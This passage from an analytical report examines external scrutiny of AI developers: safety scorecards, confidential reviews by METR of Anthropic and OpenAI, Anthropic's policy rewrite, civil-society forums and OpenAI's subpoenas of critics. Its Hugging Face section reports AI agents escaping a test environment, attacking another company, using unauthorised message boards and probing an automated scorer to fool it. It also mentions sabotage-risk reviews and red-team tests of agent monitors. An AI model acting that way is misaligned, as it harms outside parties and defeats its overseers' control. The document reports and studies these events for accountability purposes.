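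The institute's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Some, including Anthropic, had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". During the same period, though, these four companies and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks.

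Mistral, which came last, argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. It said customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models independently. The company made a similar complaint to the news agency AFP, in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

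Mistral's objection is reasonable for tests of built-in safeguards, because open-weight developers leave some of those safeguards to their customers. It doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework or why it ignored the survey. IBM and AI21 Labs ranked in the top three of the Stanford index with open-weight models, while the Mistral model the researchers assessed was not available to download.

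Companies could also question how neutral the graders are. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, had backed AIWI's campaign, and another, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. A strict panel may mark every company too harshly, but that alone wouldn't explain why one company ranks above another.

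### Whether ratings change conduct

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. His evidence was that more than half of them now took part, after showing little or no interest at first. However, participation had not grown since the previous edition. Five of eight companies answered in winter 2025 and five of nine in 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out. Taking part shows only that a company cares about its grade, and the company may find it easier to fill in a form than to change its practices.

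Wan and colleagues have more specific evidence, though it too concerns documentation. An earlier study of the White House commitments found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and the researchers credit some of those disclosures to the index. The study and the index used different sets of companies and different criteria, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The disclosures also don't show whether any company improved its security.

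Better documentation can still affect conduct indirectly by making lapses easier to notice. But raters can seldom check companies' descriptions themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its panel found that several companies' treatment of whistleblowers did not match their policies.

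Companies have improved least on the scorecard items that take more work. Both the winter 2025 and July 2026 editions asked about human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. No company had run one on the main model the institute assessed in July. In both editions, every company also scored zero on measuring how well its whistleblowing system worked and on having an outside body certify it. Half a year is a short time for such changes, but the results fit the view that companies start with the easiest improvements.

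Honest answers can also attract criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of new models, and it admitted that the testing finished only after its staff had used the models widely for some time. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess those risks earlier. The advice was sound, but a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that leaving the question blank is safer.

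Neither rater claims that scorecards are enough. The institute's panel argued that frontier AI safety needs external verification and can't rely on companies governing themselves. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about subjects such as training data, and suggest that governments consider requiring it. They say the 2023 edition had already helped shape the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Those rules also apply to companies that never answered the researchers' questions.

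## Unpublished drafts and evidence shown to outside reviewers

A rater who relies on questionnaires learns only what companies choose to write down. Companies have shown some outsiders more, including draft safety reports, passages the public can't read and the records of a serious incident. This reverses the right of reply, in which a critic shows a draft to a company. The company also sets conditions on the outsider's access.

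### How confidential access works

The company usually chooses the reviewer and the subject of the review, because only it can grant access to its unpublished material. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review its safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model it would let anyone download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain the model to cross the danger thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that improved its tests of dangerous capabilities, concerned catastrophic risk and took no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

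These limits made the advice easy to use. They also excluded any test that would have taken two months, however informative, and any argument that OpenAI shouldn't release the model at all.

Reviewers who see both the full and public versions of a document can judge whether the company removed genuine secrets or embarrassing facts. METR has disclosed that some companies have gone beyond redaction and required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

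METR can afford its policy of not charging the companies it reviews. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A reviewer with less money might have to choose between charging a fee and turning down the work.

Reviewers may be free to publish a disagreement but not the evidence for it. If the company thinks the criticism is unfair, it can't easily argue back without revealing more private information. The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy gave this as a reason for being cautious about outside review, since access to private information gives reviewers the credibility to comment on it publicly. Sharing private material also creates a security risk. Attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believes they reached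 nothing sensitive.

The same employee thought it would be hard to find reviewers everyone would accept as impartial. Many of Anthropic's staff have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to do the reviews. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading companies, which addresses the financial conflict but not the friendships.

### The 2026 change to the Responsible Scaling Policy

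Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. Semafor, a news site, reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience and said it would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

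Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI systems that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong case that neither misuse nor theft of the model would significantly help even a state-backed team cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own security plan for that stage is to fund and complete ambitious research projects on resisting the best-resourced attackers, but it could complete every project and still be unable to keep those attackers out.

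Anthropic also promised to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The roadmaps contain goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't regard as hard commitments. The reports give its assessment of how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was competition. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

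The employee who led the rewrite gave another reason, based on what he had seen inside the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost, if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he expected more honest risk assessments once a worrying result no longer required the company to pause or slow down. That seems plausible, but Anthropic could also have relieved the pressure without dropping the pledge, by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

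Critics objected that a company which can cancel a promise when it becomes hard to keep hasn't made one. Some had expected Anthropic to adjust the required safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the pause. They said employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. The employee replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. He had also seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Both sides may be right, since a company can reserve a right in writing while its staff give people a different impression in conversation.

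The critics' disagreement with Anthropic depends partly on whether pausing alone would do any good. The employee thought it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money, because there would probably be a long period when the company could neither prove that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. A critic who expects a pause to prompt government action will reach the opposite conclusion. Neither side can point to a leading developer that has paused alone under that policy.

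Anthropic showed the new policy to some people before releasing it. The employee received private comments on previews, including many questions about how different audiences would interpret the change. It is unclear how many of these readers worked outside Anthropic. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) does not credit any outside reader with a change to version 3.0 before its release.

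The log does credit readers with two changes made afterwards. They had pointed out unclear passages, and on 2 April Anthropic clarified both in version 3.1:

- Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to the productivity of researchers.
- Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one.

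Anthropic said neither change significantly altered the policy's substance. The second did not meet the critics' main objection, because being free to pause is not a promise to pause. Readers influenced the wording within six weeks, but Anthropic did not restore the pledge.

In the policy, Anthropic commits to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the conditional commitments that AI Lab Watch had recommended, but it is weak evidence that the project influenced Anthropic, because METR had proposed a related exception in 2023, when it helped develop the idea of such policies. Such a promise has little effect unless Anthropic can find out what its competitors are doing, which the employee considered very hard.

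### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the rewrite. The first was a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which an AI model undermines the work of the people relying on it. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without redactions, then asked for further evidence, which Anthropic gave in writing and in conversation. METR found the redactions justified on balance. The exchange led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review.

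The reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and they acknowledged that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. A reviewer with an unredacted draft can check whether the company's argument makes sense and whether the public version is misleading, but cannot check evidence that the company left out of both versions.

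Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR, which had received an unredacted copy, responded on 12 March. It published separate reviews of the February version and a revised version from 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would have improved the report in places. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ.

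METR published both, which let readers see how its assessment changed after Anthropic revised the report. METR also expected Anthropic to update the public version, and said it would publish another review if the update materially affected its opinions. This was a sensible precaution, since a company could otherwise get a favourable review of one text and publish another.

METR used the same approach in May, when it published original and updated reviews of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on evidence from the previous review. That evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders without access would probably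 never have known that the internal review existed.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and another on automated research. The reviews are dated 20 October and 5 November. Reviewing a single section lets specialists examine it closely, but neither review amounts to approval of the whole report.

Anthropic could have stopped inviting these reviews without breaking its policy. The policy requires outside review only once Anthropic's models are "highly capable", a threshold based on AI's ability to replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Until then, Anthropic says only that it aims for outside review. The employee who led the rewrite said the late deadline was partly meant to push Anthropic to gain experience before review became compulsory. He also thought the threshold should ideally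 have been somewhat lower.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewer. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but the change will matter only if the trust uses its power. It also doesn't give critics a way to nominate reviewers.

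### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Two worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

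On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark used in the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a reasonable question, though the answer might shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's training.

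OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July onwards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gave only the shorter period. OpenAI had said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators had no mandate to examine either. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, its planned fixes or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

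The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI, but they came back twice, for a total of six days, because their first two drafts had raised questions about the evidence. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit it added a larger set, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The new set was much better for learning what typical agents did, since the first search had favoured those involved in the attack. The investigators also discovered that they had mistaken the name of a leading agent for a phase of the project.

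The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which they needed because they did not have time to read all the transcripts. The model they mainly used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also been involved in the incident. They warned that its judgement was often poor and that they had probably missed some of its errors.

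According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents to do a thorough investigation. OpenAI did not let the investigators run the main model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not study the training.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is more informative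 than an unexplained redaction, but readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and acknowledged that this affected how they drafted and redacted it, but they stood by their conclusions.

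Critics argued that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI had chosen the dates, could edit out facts and could refuse to invite the same people again. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI had extended the investigation twice when it could have refused. The extensions are good evidence that OpenAI was willing to help with the questions it had agreed to, but weaker evidence of general openness, because they did not add any of the subjects it had excluded.

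The investigation still corrected the public account of the attack. Forlini explained that the media had commonly described it as an attempt to steal the test answers. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion alone, but readers would have had less reason to believe it.

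OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The report drew partly on the outside investigation, but Wijk and colleagues had not seen it beforehand and did not verify its claims. A reader could easily assume they had. OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents, according to Forlini, although the instructions were one of the seven subjects it had agreed to let outsiders investigate.

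### Better information or influence over decisions

The timing of a review limits what it can change. A company can use advice about a test when deciding whether to release a model, but a review published after the release can at most affect the next release.

| Subject | When the outsiders did or published their work | What they could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b | While OpenAI was assessing the model | The tests, within a 14-day limit |
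| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Review published a month after the report | Later versions of the report |
| The Hugging Face attack | Investigation began 16 days after the period in scope | The evidence they received and the public account |

OpenAI's request for help with gpt-oss-120b offered the best opportunity to influence a decision, even though it set the narrowest limits. METR's advice reached the people running the tests and the internal group that considers their results. But a recommendation can improve a test without changing the outcome, and the number of recommendations doesn't show how much they mattered. To judge their effect, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI had planned before it received the advice.

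Access can also influence a company before the reviewer has said anything. The Anthropic employee recalled colleagues pointing out that if they changed a safeguard, they would have to explain why in the next update to a public report. Staff may take more care over such a decision if they also expect an outside reviewer to read the explanation. His account comes from inside the company and concerns publication rather than outside review, but either could plausibly affect conduct this way without leaving a visible trace. If so, regular reviews would probably be more useful than occasional ones, because staff would always be expecting another.

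A company that controls what a reviewer can publish also has some control over what legislators learn. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving AI agents. METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on developers, so a reviewer who had negotiated better terms for publication would have had more to tell the senators.

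The evidence so far clearly shows that access has given outsiders better information and led to changes in drafts. It is much harder to find a case where a company cancelled a release, restored a promise or adopted a costly safeguard because of a reviewer's private advice. The confidentiality that made access possible may also hide some cases. A critic who wants influence could ask for a review before the company makes its decision, and ask the company to publish its response to each recommendation, with reasons for any it rejects.

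### The promise to embed outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026, when both promised to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators could see decisions while managers were still making them, and might notice problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

Giving an evaluator the same access as an employee leaves the most important terms open. An engineer and a board secretary are both employees, but they see very different things. Employees also have to keep secrets, so an evaluator under the same duty might learn a great deal but be able to publish very little. It also matters who can dismiss the evaluator and whether the evaluator can publish a warning that the company disputes.

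METR had already done shorter work of this kind. In March 2026, before the promises, it published an account of how a member of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and had also found new vulnerabilities. These findings were probably more useful to the companies than general criticism, because engineers could fix specific faults.

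METR's announcement did not mention the September promise, so the work at OpenAI may have been a separate project. METR's publications up to 5 November also do not include terms for a permanent evaluator at either company, though another organisation could have agreed to fill the role. Three weeks of testing one system is much less than the promise seemed to offer. An evaluator who stayed for a year could see whether the company fixed the faults and whether it treated later warnings differently. They would also have more time to make friends there, and more to lose if the company asked them to leave.

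## How private engagement fails

Unlike the reviewers whom OpenAI and Anthropic invited in, who had written terms to work from, some of Anthropic's early supporters seem to have had only their memory of what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them. They believed the company would not advance the frontier of AI capability. In practice, this meant not releasing a model clearly better than its rivals' best, because that would push the rivals to move faster.

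### An assurance that left no record

The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic launched the Claude 3 model family and announced that it "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". People who thought the company had ruled out such a release compared their accounts in the comments on a forum post, *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*. These accounts, and one that appeared later, differ in how close each person was to the source.

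| Who | How they knew | What they understood |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic | He had talked to Amodei | Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" |
| Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI | A long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 | Anthropic would build leading models for safety research but release only second-best ones |
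| Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, a crypto exchange that invested in Anthropic | A critic of Anthropic reported his view | Much the same as Moskovitz |
| An Anthropic employee whom another commenter called Evan | Enquiries before joining the company | Anthropic would think carefully about releases but had not ruled out advancing the state of the art |

Moskovitz's original statement is no longer online, according to someone who had read it. His wording survives in quotations, including one in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about Anthropic's next model. The post also mentions similar accounts from non-public sources, but calls the assurance "not a hard public commitment".

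Moskovitz and Gwern are the best witnesses because each described his own dealings with Amodei, but their accounts are not fully independent. Gwern wrote his about 17 months after the conversation, when Moskovitz's version was already circulating, and said he had the same impression as everyone else. Memories of a conversation can shift to match what other people say about it. The employee also spoke from experience, but as a job candidate he may not have heard what an investor heard, and he had an interest in defending his employer.

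Anthropic's conduct in 2022 fits Gwern's account. That summer, Amodei decided not to release an early version of the company's chatbot. But the company's pitch to investors, which later leaked, predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Some commenters thought Amodei must have misled either the investors or Moskovitz. Gwern disagreed, suggesting that Anthropic could keep its best model private and have so much in reserve that no newcomer would dare to compete. Another commenter doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that planned never to sell a better product than its main rival.

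Anthropic's answer became public through a commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, who had asked the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said no and added that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead of other models when it came out. That settles what the policy was in 2024, but not what Amodei said in 2022.

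The employee in the March discussion pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted in September 2023, between the two dates. Under that policy, the company based release decisions on the harm a model could do, regardless of what its rivals had released. A critic replied that the policy's text was compatible with both pushing the frontier and staying behind it, so a reader who believed the earlier assurance would not have noticed a change.

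Even a recording of the 2022 conversation might not have settled whether Anthropic broke its commitment, because "meaningfully" was open to interpretation. The company's launch table compared Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, with the original GPT-4 from a year earlier. A newer version of GPT-4 beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores. Nobody had published the newer version's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Opus did especially well. Depending on the test, then, Claude 3 was either ahead of competing models or slightly behind them.

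A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* cited the episode as evidence that Amodei had lied to an investor, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. Moskovitz and Gwern may have mistaken a loose description of current plans for a firm promise, or Amodei may have been vague on purpose. He may also have made the commitment sincerely and changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about a month after Gwern's conversation. A single email from 2022 could have ruled out some of these explanations.

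Whichever is right, the ambiguity did Anthropic little harm at the time and probably helped it recruit people who did not want to join a race. In the earlier model of promise-keeping, the chance of anyone proving a breach was close to zero. The company did lose some goodwill over it later. When one commenter asked another about sharing technical ideas with Anthropic, the second said they would probably pause such things for a while.

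A written promise may not hold either, as Anthropic showed in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. But critics could quote the old text, and the company had to defend the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did so in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism. Nobody at Anthropic had to explain abandoning a private assurance that the company could deny giving.

### A seat at the table without influence

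Moskovitz and Gwern at least talked to the person who made the decisions. A critic who joins a standing forum with companies may spend a year in meetings without learning whether anyone with authority is listening.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with outsiders. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. One of these groups, the international digital rights organisation Access Now, wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and that ethical principles could only be a first step.

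Access Now resigned from the Partnership about a year later, in October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it said that civil society had an increasingly small role there. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

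These are separate complaints, and the second is weaker evidence of failure. The Partnership tried to build consensus among its members, and because Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, it was unlikely to call for a ban. Access Now could have foreseen this when it joined. Still, the Partnership could take a firm position when it wanted to, as it had in opposing the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial.

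The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice took time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. It chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. She believed that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but declined to name the companies or organisations that took part.

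Lyons may have been right, since a year is a short time to change a large company, but outsiders couldn't check. The contest shows that companies took part in something, which Access Now had found insufficient. Without names, nobody could ask the companies what they had changed. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so a member group couldn't easily show its supporters what it had achieved.

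In June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to the police, a subject on which the Partnership had taken no position. Several of the Partnership's members, including the American Civil Liberties Union, were also campaigning for legal bans in cities and states. We can't tell how much the protests and the campaigns each contributed, or whether private conversations helped.

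Leaving did not make companies much more responsive to Access Now. In May 2021 it wrote to the leaders of 26 internet and telecommunications companies and asked each for one specific, achievable improvement. Only Verizon Media, Kakao and Vodafone answered by the 1 June deadline, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, though more replies came later. The letters had one advantage over membership, since Access Now could say after a few weeks which companies had answered a specific question.

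### When secrecy undermines the critic's word

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, left a similar body, the Global Network Initiative, seven years before Access Now's departure. The Initiative brings technology companies together with human rights groups, academics and investors to protect free expression and privacy against government demands. EFF helped negotiate the Initiative's principles over two years and was a member from its launch in 2008. One of the Initiative's main achievements was setting up independent assessments of whether Google, Microsoft and Yahoo followed those principles.

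In June 2013, Edward Snowden began leaking documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. American law prevented the companies from discussing many of the demands they received, even with fellow members. EFF resigned that October. In its letter, Danny O'Brien and Jillian York wrote that EFF was no longer comfortable taking part when it could not know what compromises the companies might be making under government pressure. They also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover weaknesses a government had secretly introduced.

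O'Brien and York acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the secrecy and that the Initiative had publicly asked for permission to disclose more. They did not accuse the companies of bad faith. In January 2014 the Initiative reported that all three companies complied with its principles, but conceded that secrecy laws had kept the assessors from examining national security demands. That concession supported EFF's main point about the audits. Other civil society members, such as Human Rights Watch, stayed. They could reasonably have thought the Initiative was still useful against censorship and surveillance by other governments.

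EFF remained free to criticise surveillance and did so loudly, but the secrecy still harmed it by making its membership misleading. Someone who saw EFF's name beside Google's on a joint statement might have assumed that EFF knew what Google was doing. METR's staff face almost the reverse problem, because they may know a great deal about a developer that they can't repeat. In both cases, the public may take more reassurance from the critic's involvement than the critic could publicly justify.

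The comparison is limited because the law imposed the secrecy on the Initiative's members, whereas an AI developer that insists on confidentiality usually does so by choice. A critic can negotiate with the developer or refuse to sign.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also use legal demands against critics. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. A subpoena goes further than the cease-and-desist letter that AIWI received, because a court can enforce its demand for documents or testimony.

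One recipient was Encode, a non-profit with three staff that had worked to pass California's AI safety law, SB 53. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received a second subpoena, addressed to him personally. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi reprinted Calvin's account, which says a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his door one August evening as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

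OpenAI asked Encode for documents about any role Musk had played in founding the nonprofit, and for any communications with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. Calvin said there were none. OpenAI also asked for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (2025).

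The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project received a nearly identical demand, which covered his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. He said in an interview that OpenAI had asked about every former employee and every congressional office the group had spoken to. This may be the most damaging kind of question for a group that depends on insiders' trust, because an engineer who reads about such a demand will wonder whether a confidential conversation with a critic could end up with the employer's lawyers.

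OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a routine part of the case. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that it had commented on SB 53 without opposing it. Encode had filed a court brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, so it was fair to ask about its links with him.

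Kwon had less basis for suspecting The Midas Project. He described it as one of several groups, some "suddenly newly formed", that had campaigned in support of Musk's position. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports Johnston's reply that his group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. The group had even said that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Johnston added that he would have told OpenAI all this if it had asked even once.

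OpenAI might answer that it couldn't rely on a friendly email, since a group with something to hide could lie, whereas people who mislead a court risk penalties. That would justify the questions about funding, but it doesn't explain the demand for everything Encode had written about SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on whether Musk was behind the group. A company that wanted to learn how its opponents had lobbied for the law would have asked for the same documents. But lawyers tend to draft subpoenas broadly and expect to negotiate, so the wording alone doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate Encode.

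Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August 2025 a federal magistrate judge in California temporarily blocked OpenAI from gathering further evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg. These subjects overlapped with what OpenAI had asked Encode for earlier that month. The judge was ruling on timing and did not find that OpenAI had harassed anyone.

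The recipients describe several effects, some of which began before they handed over any documents. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He had already told the press that the documents about Musk didn't exist, but he held back the full story until the governor signed SB 53 because he didn't want to distract from the bill. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project after reading news reports about the dispute. An organisation that can't get insurance may have trouble recruiting board members, who could be personally liable if someone sued.

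These accounts come from the people who received the subpoenas, who had an interest in publicising the harm, and the attention may have helped them attract donors. Both groups had criticised OpenAI in public, so the dispute did not grow out of a failed private negotiation. The dispute is still a warning to critics who expect discretion to protect them, because a subpoena can reach private correspondence as easily as public statements, and even friendly emails to a company may interest its lawyers.

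### Safeguards for critics

A critic who receives a spoken assurance can write it down the same day and send it to the person who gave it:

> Thank you for talking to me this morning. I understood you to say that, until the end of 2027, your company will not release a model that beats the best model already for sale on more than two of the five tests we discussed. If I have misunderstood, or if this is your current plan and not a commitment, please tell me by Friday. I'm keeping this note as my record of the conversation.

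The recipient may not reply, and silence would not amount to agreement, but the critic would still have evidence of what they understood at the time. Neither Moskovitz nor Gwern has produced such evidence. A correction would be even more useful. If the company answers that it was only describing its plans, the critic knows not to invest, take a job or stay quiet because of them. Some companies keep a public list of their promises, as Anthropic does in *Voluntary commitments*, and a critic can ask for the assurance to be added. One commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* suggested reading any AI company's commitment as a statement of what it currently expects to want, unless someone could sue or fine it for a breach.

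Keeping records also creates a risk, because OpenAI's subpoenas sought this kind of correspondence. A group can reduce the risk by storing notes of what companies promised separately from anything that could identify an insider, and by deciding how long to keep each. It has to do this before a dispute begins, since courts can punish people who destroy documents that may be evidence.

A publication date protects against talks that never end. Access Now could have told the Partnership when it joined that after twelve months it would report publicly which companies had consulted civil society, and about what. The Partnership could then have shown its results or explained the delay, and Access Now would have had more than a general impression to cite in its letter. Setting the date at the start also makes it look less like a threat. If the company asks for more time, the critic can agree in exchange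 for something specific, such as a written answer to one of its questions.

Access Now and EFF were free to resign and to publish their reasons. A critic that signs a confidentiality agreement should keep the same freedom. The agreement can protect the company's secrets while letting the critic announce that the talks have ended, list the subjects that went unanswered, and remove its name from joint statements. No contract can override a government secrecy order, so a critic that suspects such an order applies can say publicly that its review didn't cover national security.

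Money from the company would weaken all of these protections, because a critic who may lose a grant by leaving is less free to leave. But refusing that money doesn't make a group fully independent. The Midas Project's largest institutional grant by late 2024 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that this affected the group's work, and it criticised several developers. But many of the people willing to pay for scrutiny of AI companies made their money in technology, and some own part of those companies. A small group can at least publish its donors' stakes and avoid depending on any one donor. It also needs money it can spend quickly on a lawyer, since it can't count on finding one who will work for free.

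## Shareholder pressure compared with private engagement

Shareholders who think an AI developer is careless can write letters and ask for meetings, as other critics do, but they also have legal rights they can use if the company ignores them.

### From a private letter to a vote

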